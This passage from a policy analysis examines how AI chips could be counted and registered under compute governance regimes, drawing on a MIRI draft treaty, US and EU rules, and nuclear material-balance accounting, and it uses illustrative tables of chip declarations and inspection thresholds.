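The rule also prevents double-counting of memory bandwidth. Some chips can reach extra memory over the links they use to communicate with other chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's notes, bandwidth that an exporter has counted as a connection to other chips doesn't count again as memory bandwidth. All other bandwidth to memory must count as memory bandwidth, so an exporter can't leave a memory link out of both figures. This requirement works like the residual clause in the UN Register of Conventional Arms.

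### A treaty limit of 16 H100s

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much lower threshold. This draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and would have the United States and China lead a ban on large training runs. Governments would have to declare and monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The executive order's threshold was more than 6,000 times as high, if it is read as counting 16-bit operations.

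The proposed treaty sets its chip threshold at 16 H100s because of how long a banned training run would take on that many chips. The treaty would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the higher one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

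The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824, both without sparsity. The two measures give different counts for some newer chips, and the draft doesn't specify which takes priority. A cluster is also covered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The table shows how many chips it takes to exceed each limit.

| Chip | Memory per chip | Exceeds 16-bit speed limit | Exceeds TPP limit | Exceeds memory limit |
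|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 17 | 17 | 10 |
| H20 | 96 GB | 107 | 107 | 14 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 7 | 5 | 5 |

Someone with six B300s could argue that the chips are below the limit when measured by 16-bit speed, but the memory limit would cover them anyway. The memory limit makes the biggest difference for the H20, which is slow for its amount of memory. Scher and colleagues think speed matters more than memory overall, and they added the memory limit to stop people from training a model across several small, undeclared clusters.

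The draft's definition covers clusters "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents, and a later article exempts those with "less than" 16, so a cluster of exactly 16 is in neither group. Two ordinary eight-chip servers, a common setup, have exactly 16 H100s.

The number 15,824 also appears with two meanings. It is the TPP of one H100 (989 × 16 bits) and the combined speed of 16 H100s in trillions of operations per second (989 × 16 chips). An official who confused the two would be wrong by a factor of 16.

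The treaty draft defines the edge of a cluster more broadly than either American text.

| | Executive order | Commerce Department draft | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same location | Required | Not required | Sufficient by itself |
| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s required | Over 300 Gbit/s required | Over 25 Gbit/s sufficient by itself |
| Size | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second | More than 16 H100-equivalents, or 1,280 GB of memory |
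| Number format | Not named | Not named | 16-bit, or TPP |

The MIRI draft also counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, even over long distances and slow links. Inspectors calculate a cluster's size by adding up the TPP of its chips. A company that split 120,000 H100s between two linked sites would still have to declare all of them.

Under the broad definition, if 20 unrelated companies each keep an eight-H100 server in the same commercial data centre, those 160 chips count as one cluster. That makes sense for monitoring, since somebody could connect the servers later, but the total would be a poor guide to what any one of the companies could train.

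### Checking a register against sales records

Under the MIRI draft, each government has 120 days to register its clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and connections of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Each government reports the chips in its own territory, so a chip that an American company rents from a data centre in Japan appears only in Japan's register. Serial numbers would let inspectors find a chip that two governments had listed.

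Broken chips stay in the register, counted as working, until inspectors certify their destruction. This overstates working capacity, but it stops a government from hiding chips by claiming they have failed.

To check the register, Scher and colleagues want authorities to collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server makers. The authorities would compare the buyers in these records with the owners of declared clusters, and foreign inspectors would check samples. Here is a made-up example for one country.

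| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Sold to buyers in the country | 100,000 |
| Exported since | 3,000 |
| Certified as destroyed | 1,000 |
| Should still be in the country | 96,000 |
| In the register | 90,000 |
| Unexplained | 6,000 |

The missing 6,000 aren't proof of cheating, because owners needn't declare small groups of chips. If they are all H100s, they could be in 400 separate groups of 15, which would be legal. They could also be in one secret data centre, which could finish a banned training run in about two days at half its peak 8-bit speed. Inspectors can't tell which from the sales records, so they would need to find the chips.

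Using records from both chip makers and server makers risks double-counting. If 70,000 of the 100,000 chips went through server makers, adding the two sets of records would give 170,000 sales. The register would then seem to be missing 76,000 chips instead of 6,000, and a government could face a false accusation. To avoid this, the authorities could take the total from the chip makers' records and use the server makers' records only to trace where chips went.

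Sales records also become less useful as chips change hands, because a record may name only the first buyer. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. The researchers rate sales records as very useful for finding domestic clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for clusters of 100 or fewer. Their timetable allows one day to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents and two years to find the smallest clusters the treaty would cover. They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

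### Reporting in megawatts

The European Union's reporting scheme covers far more data centres than the American thresholds would have, but its purpose is to measure energy efficiency. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power have had to report information such as their energy and water use each year. They don't have to report the number or model of their AI chips.

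Two operators with 500 kilowatts each would report the same installed power even if one ran hundreds of H100s and the other had no AI chips. An operator that replaced H100s with B200s could increase its computing power by almost 50% without changing its installed power.

Annual energy use shows how busy the equipment is, but not what it does. Running 500 kilowatts of equipment at full power for a year takes 4,380 megawatt-hours. If the equipment used half that, it might have run AI models at full power for six months or a bank's website at half power all year.

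The United States also uses power to define large AI projects. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, a July 2025 White House order meant to speed up construction, defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. Meeting this threshold helps a project qualify for support rather than making it subject to reporting, so developers have a reason to make their projects seem bigger. A developer with two 60-megawatt buildings would want to call them one project under this order and two separate clusters under a reporting rule.

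The order counts only new load, so a new 110-megawatt site qualifies but a site that grows from 80 to 160 megawatts doesn't.

Power figures are still useful for checking other reports, because it's hard to hide a large data centre's electricity supply. If an owner declares 10,000 H100s, the chips should draw about 7 megawatts and the whole site about 14. A reading of 60 megawatts would be a good reason for an inspector to visit, although it wouldn't show which chips were missing from the declaration.

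## Which counting rules should a compute reporting regime adopt?

Researchers have proposed several registries of AI chips, and they broadly agree that a record should identify each chip and give its location. They have spent much less time on what a regulator should count as one chip and which company should report it.

### What existing proposals leave open

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines a treaty under which governments give an international organisation an up-to-date list of every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory, including each chip's location, technical specifications and unique identifier. Baker offers this as evidence that methods from nuclear arms control could work for chips, not as a policy recommendation, and leaves open which chips the treaty would cover.

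Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that "AI chip owners / data center operators" register their chips and update the record after a sale. They defer to US export controls for the definition of an AI chip, and think a registry could be running within a year, given strong political will. But the slash leaves it unclear who must register a chip when its owner and operator are different companies. Both could register it, or each could assume the other had.

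*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes two registers. In one, chip makers, factories and suppliers report production volumes, specifications and sales. The other is a central database that tracks each finished chip by serial number as it changes hands. If Nvidia reported the chips it sells and TSMC reported the chips it makes for Nvidia, adding up the entries in the first register would count those chips twice. Al Ramiah and colleagues write that the first step is to define "high-performance AI chip", perhaps using MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests, but leave the definition to a future working group.

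These three proposals don't settle whether a package with two dies is one chip or two. They are mainly meant to catch violations, and a registry does seem useful for that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a register that follows chips from factory to destruction, compares it to nuclear material accounts, and rates it feasible in the near term. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that a registry works especially well against developers who spread a banned training run over many small sites, because they need more chips than they would at one site.

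Most of the rules below have no published source. They are suggestions for avoiding the counting mistakes that governments, companies and analysts have made.

### One record for each chip

The base unit should be the chip, meaning one sealed package with at least one compute die. Each record should also give the number of compute dies, so that readers can convert chips to dies.

Nvidia's renaming of the Rubin rack would not have affected counts under this rule, because it changed neither the number of packages nor the number of dies. The rule also works for the B300 server, which has 16 dies, although sources disagree about whether they are in eight packages or 16. An inspector can settle that by opening the server and counting the packages.

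The rule is less informative for Cerebras, which makes one enormous chip from an entire wafer. The register would correctly count that chip as one, the same as an H20, so a regulator also needs a measure of computing power.

Reports should list unpackaged dies separately. Otherwise the 2 million dies that Huawei reportedly got from TSMC would not be counted until Huawei packaged them. When a factory joins two dies in a package, it should subtract two from its count of unpackaged dies and register one chip.

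The regulator also has to decide which chip models to include. A performance threshold alone encourages companies to design chips that fall just below it, so it is safer to list the models by name, as the CFE Treaty did for tanks, and add new ones when they go on sale. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues for a low threshold, because a registry costs little to run and makes it much easier to extend oversight to a chip later. But the threshold can't be too low, since Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring gaming chips, which people keep at home, could seriously invade their privacy.

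An invented record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Serial number | 0047-2219 |
| Model | Nvidia B300, GB300 rack version |
| Compute dies | 2 |
| Server, rack and site | Tray 7, rack 31, Northfield |
| Operator, who reports | A cloud company |
| Owner | An investment fund |
| User | An AI developer |
| Status on 31 December 2026 | In use |

### Servers and racks as labels

Each chip's record names its server, rack and site, but only as labels. A company with 100 NVL72 racks would file 7,200 records, one for each chip. The regulator could count the racks from the distinct rack labels, so the report would need no separate rack entry that someone might add to the chip total. If technicians moved a server to another site, its chips would get new labels and the national total would stay the same.

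"Cluster" should not be one of the labels, because each law or draft treaty defines it differently. A separate table of the network links within and between sites, with the speed of each, would be better. A regulator could use it to calculate the size of a cluster under any current or future definition.

### Who should report?

The operator, the company that runs the chips, is the best party to report them. Its technicians can read the serial numbers, and it knows when a chip breaks or moves. The owner may be a distant investment fund, and the user may change every week.

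The cloud firm in the earlier example owns 10,000 chips and rents half of them to a developer that owns 3,000. If each company runs the chips it owns, the cloud firm reports 10,000 and the developer reports 3,000, which gives the correct total of 13,000. The cloud firm lists the developer as the user of 5,000 of its chips, so readers can still see that the developer uses 8,000. A cloud company that builds its own servers must also report, even though it doesn't sell them.

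Some cases need extra rules. A warehouse should report the chips it stores. The sender of a chip should keep reporting it until the recipient confirms that it has arrived, as in plutonium accounting. A landlord that provides only a building and electricity does not count as the operator. If many customers share a chip, the operator should enter "shared" instead of naming one customer.

If there is only one reporter, nobody else's report can confirm its figures, so chip makers should still hand over their sales records. Al Ramiah and colleagues also suggest checking factory logs, customs documents and the purchase records of large users. The regulator should compare all of these with the operators' reports but never add them to the total.

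### One date and four statuses

All operators should report what they hold as of the same moment, for example midnight UTC on 31 December. Otherwise, chips that one company sells to another between their reporting dates could appear in both reports.

The register should list each chip as in use, stored, in transit or retired. "In use" should mean installed and switched on, however busy the chip is. A chip that exists only in a contract or an announcement has no serial number, so it can't be entered in the register.

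Retired chips should stay in the database but not count toward the total. Reporting a working chip as scrap would be an easy way to hide it, so Baker suggests that inspectors watch chips being destroyed, or that owners store old chips until they are obsolete. Baker would also limit the time a chip can spend in transit and require a minimum stay at each site. Otherwise, an operator could claim that any chip an inspector asked to see had left the day before.

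### Raw counts and a dated conversion table

The regulator should also publish a total converted into H100-equivalents, alongside the raw count of each chip model and the version of the conversion table it used. Part of such a table might look like this.

| Version 1, 31 December 2026: value of one chip in H100s | 16-bit, dense | 8-bit, dense | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
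| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| TPU v4 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| B200 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| B300 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.79 |

*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026), which proposes a way of metering AI computing, also requires dense speeds. If a maker publishes only a speed with sparsity, it halves that figure and records the original convention. The record is important because halving doesn't always work. For the B300's 4-bit speed, halving would give 10,000 trillion operations per second instead of the real 15,000.

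The same paper treats the H100 as a reference chip that can be replaced. Replacing it would only rescale the totals. If the B200 became the unit, every 8-bit total would be divided by 2.53, while every ranking and growth rate would stay the same. A newer unit would have some benefit, because the H100 will eventually be obsolete and few people will have a feel for what one can do. But readers who missed the change would mistake the lower totals for a loss of most of the world's computing power.

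Changing the number format is a bigger step, because it changes how much each type of chip counts relative to the others. A country with 100,000 H100s and 100,000 TPU v4s has about 128,000 H100-equivalents at 16 bits and 114,000 at 8 bits. If the regulator switched from 16 to 8 bits between two reports, the country's reported total would fall by 11% even if it still had the same chips.

A sensible compromise is to keep the H100 permanently as the reference chip and change the number format only when most developers have moved to a new one. When the format changes, the regulator should publish at least one year's total in both the old and new formats. Since it also publishes raw counts, anyone can recalculate the totals for earlier years.

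The same hardware can train better models each year, which is a good reason for a government to lower a legal limit over time but does not require it to revise the unit. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024.

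### Speed, memory or power?

The regulator also has to choose which performance measure the conversion table uses. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Nvidia's B200 has about seven times the 16-bit speed of its A100 and about four times the memory bandwidth. A company that replaced every A100 with a B200 would therefore report about seven times as much compute if the table used speed, but only about four times as much if it used bandwidth.

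Chip designers can exploit any of these measures. The H20 is the obvious example for speed.

Counting chips by their memory is no safer, because bandwidth and capacity can give very different totals. Groq makes a chip that keeps its data in a small, very fast on-chip memory. It can read about 80 terabytes a second, so by bandwidth it counts as about 24 H100s. But it holds only hundreds of megabytes, so by capacity it counts as roughly a hundredth of an H100 at most. A 70 GB model would need at least 70 of these chips.

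A limit in megawatts would favour efficient designs. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI chips, finds that AMD's MI300 uses 81% as much power as H100s of the same total speed, and Cerebras's CS-3 system 54% as much. A company that bought Cerebras machines could fit almost twice as much computing power under the limit as with H100s. An energy regulator may want this, but it would undermine a limit meant to restrict computing power.

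*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* combines five measures in one formula, with starting weights of 35% for speed, 20% for memory capacity, 25% for memory bandwidth, 15% for links to other chips and 5% for power. Such a formula is harder to exploit by changing one feature of a chip. But the weights come from industry experience and have not yet been calibrated. Different weights could change which country ranks higher, as with the scores that Cold War analysts gave to armies.

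A reporting regime should probably use dense speed as the headline figure, because an inspector can check it, and publish total memory capacity and bandwidth separately. Legal limits could apply to speed and memory independently, as in the MIRI draft. To stay below both limits, a company would have to buy slow chips with little memory, which would remove much of the benefit of cheating.

### Every serial number or only totals?

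Operators could send the regulator a full list of their chips or just the number of each model. A list's main advantage is that inspectors can check it by sampling. Baker describes inspectors choosing serial numbers at random and asking the operator to show them those chips. If 800 of 125,000 listed chips are missing, a sample of about 470 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 10,000 are missing, a sample of 36 is enough.

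A list of serial numbers also shows when two companies have reported the same chips, because those numbers appear twice. The regulator couldn't tell this from totals alone.

The list would take up only 4 GB, even with a 200-byte record for each of the roughly 20 million AI chips sold by late 2025. The main expense would be the labour of keeping it accurate and inspecting sites. For a sense of scale, Baker notes that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, while estimates at the time of the report put the number of large data centres in the world at 100 to 1,000, only some of which had AI chips.

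The loss of secrecy is a more serious objection. A full list would show rivals what a company had bought and might show foreign governments how many chips were at a military site. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) says that American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. The paper suggests limiting inspections to the largest clusters and to randomly chosen chips or racks. Baker is more hopeful because nearly all countries have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

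One compromise is for a national regulator to hold the full list of chips, publish only totals and give foreign inspectors a coded version. The operator would add a random number to each record and run the result through a function that produces a short code, called a hash. Nobody could work out the record from the code, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. Inspectors would choose some codes at random, and the operator would reveal those records and show them the chips. But two operators who registered the same chip would produce different codes because of the random numbers, so the national regulator would still need the full list to find duplicates.

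Someone could also copy a serial number onto another chip. Scher and Thiergart say basic serial numbers won't stop a determined cheat. They suggest a secret key stored in the chip, or a test based on the tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique. Existing chips may not protect such a key well enough against a government, so for now inspectors would also need seals and cameras.

### Do the chips add up?

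International inspectors check civilian nuclear material using material balance accounting. A facility's operator measures what it has at the start of a period, adds what arrives and subtracts what leaves to get the amount that should be there at the end. Staff then measure what is actually there, and inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for".

Here is the same calculation for an imaginary country's chips.

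| | Chips |
|---|---|
| Counted at the start of the year | 100,000 |
| Received from factories and abroad | + 40,000 |
| Shipped abroad | − 10,000 |
| Retired | − 5,000 |
| Should be there at the end | 125,000 |
| Counted at the end | 124,200 |
| Unexplained | 800 |

Some difference is normal at a plant that handles plutonium as a liquid or powder, because no measurement is exact. If a plant processes 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1%, its total could be wrong by 80 kg, enough for ten bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each, even if nobody has stolen anything. Inspectors therefore compare the difference with the measurement error they expect.

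Chips are more like finished fuel assemblies, which inspectors can count one by one. Such a count has no measurement error, so each missing chip has a cause that somebody could in principle find. Late paperwork may explain many of the missing chips. If 2% of the chips fail each year and technicians take a month to report each failure, about 200 failures will be unreported at any time. The other 600 missing chips might include stolen chips, or chips that were shipped out before the count but recorded as shipped after it.

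The 800 is also a net figure. The operators might scan every chip and find 2,100 registered chips missing and 1,300 unregistered ones present. The total would still be 124,200, so the regulator could detect these two problems only with a list of serial numbers.

A balance with no gap can still be wrong. If the counts at the start and end of the year each missed 10,000 chips, there would be no gap. If an operator reported 500 stolen chips as retired, the expected total would fall by 500 and the theft would leave no gap either. Each entry therefore needs its own check. The regulator can compare exports with what other countries say they received, and retirements with evidence of destruction. For the opening stock, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a "census" based on chip makers' records and any existing government registries.

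Nuclear inspections have had the same weakness. Inspectors repeatedly failed to detect facilities that countries had not declared, although Baker found no case in which a country tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive IAEA safeguards.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a similar balance for chip use, in which the declared uses should ideally add up to all the hours the chips were active. This could expose secret work on a declared chip, but not an undeclared chip.

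### How big a gap should trigger an inquiry?

The missing 800 chips are only 0.64% of the expected stock. But if they were H100s in one place, they could do 10^24 operations in about two weeks at half their peak 8-bit speed. The MIRI draft's ban on training runs begins at that size.

A percentage is a poor trigger because, as Scher and colleagues argue, the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. A 1% tolerance would ignore 1,250 missing chips in a country with 125,000 and 50,000 in a country with 5 million.

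A single national limit isn't enough either, because small gaps add up. Baker notes that the tolerance for each part of a verification system has to be lower than the tolerance for the whole. If 100 sites could each lose 800 chips without being questioned, 80,000 chips could disappear. Baker's rough 2023 calculations assumed that a violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, and that number should fall as training becomes more efficient.

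The regulator's response could increase with the size of the gap. Operators would have to account for every missing serial number in their next report. If more than 16 H100-equivalents were missing from one site, the regulator would ask for purchase and disposal records within a month. If more than 1,000 were missing across the country, it would send inspectors. The exact thresholds are debatable, but they should be in H100-equivalents, because 800 missing H100s would not trigger an inspection, while 800 missing B300s, worth about 2,000 H100s, would.

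The pattern of losses matters as well. A loss of about 800 chips would suggest careless records if one eight-chip server were missing at each of 100 sites, but theft if eleven complete NVL72 racks (792 chips) were missing from one warehouse. The regulator should also keep a running total, since a country that loses 800 chips every year will have lost 4,000 after five years.

Al Ramiah and colleagues include "mismatched inventories" among the violations that could lead to sanctions in their scheme for tracking chip-making equipment and components. Automatic sanctions would be a mistake for chips. Honest operators will have mismatches, and if the regulator punishes every one, operators will learn to report whatever number makes their accounts balance. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) make the related point that small-scale chip smuggling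 deserves a weaker response than an illegal training run.

### A model declaration

The imaginary country could declare its 124,200 chips as follows.

| 31 December 2026 | H100 | B200 | B300 | All chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 60,000 | 36,000 | 12,000 | 108,000 |
| Stored | 4,200 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 12,200 |
| In transit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Total in the country | 65,200 | 40,000 | 19,000 | 124,200 |
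| Less foreign-owned chips | − 10,000 | − 12,000 | − 8,000 | − 30,000 |
| Plus chips owned abroad | + 2,000 | + 3,000 | + 1,000 | + 6,000 |
| Total owned | 57,200 | 31,000 | 12,000 | 100,200 |

The country's companies and public bodies own 94,200 of the chips on its territory and 6,000 elsewhere. Adding the two totals in the table would count those 94,200 chips twice.

Three notes would go with the table. The table excludes 5,000 chips that operators retired during the year, and 800 others are missing without explanation. The count of 4,000 chips in transit comes from shipping documents, because nobody could scan them on the day. Of the 108,000 chips in use, owners had leased 50,000 to other parties, including 18,000 to foreign companies. The leases are in a note because leasing a chip changes who uses it, but not where it is or who owns it.

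The conversion would be in a separate table.

| | Chips | Compute dies | H100-equivalents, 8-bit dense | H100-equivalents, TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the country | 124,200 | 183,200 | 214,000 | 238,000 |
| Owned | 100,200 | 143,200 | 166,000 | 181,000 |

The 6,000 chips owned abroad should also appear in other countries' declarations as foreign-owned chips belonging to this country. If those declarations add up to only 5,400, regulators can compare serial numbers to find the 600 chips that are on one list but not the other.
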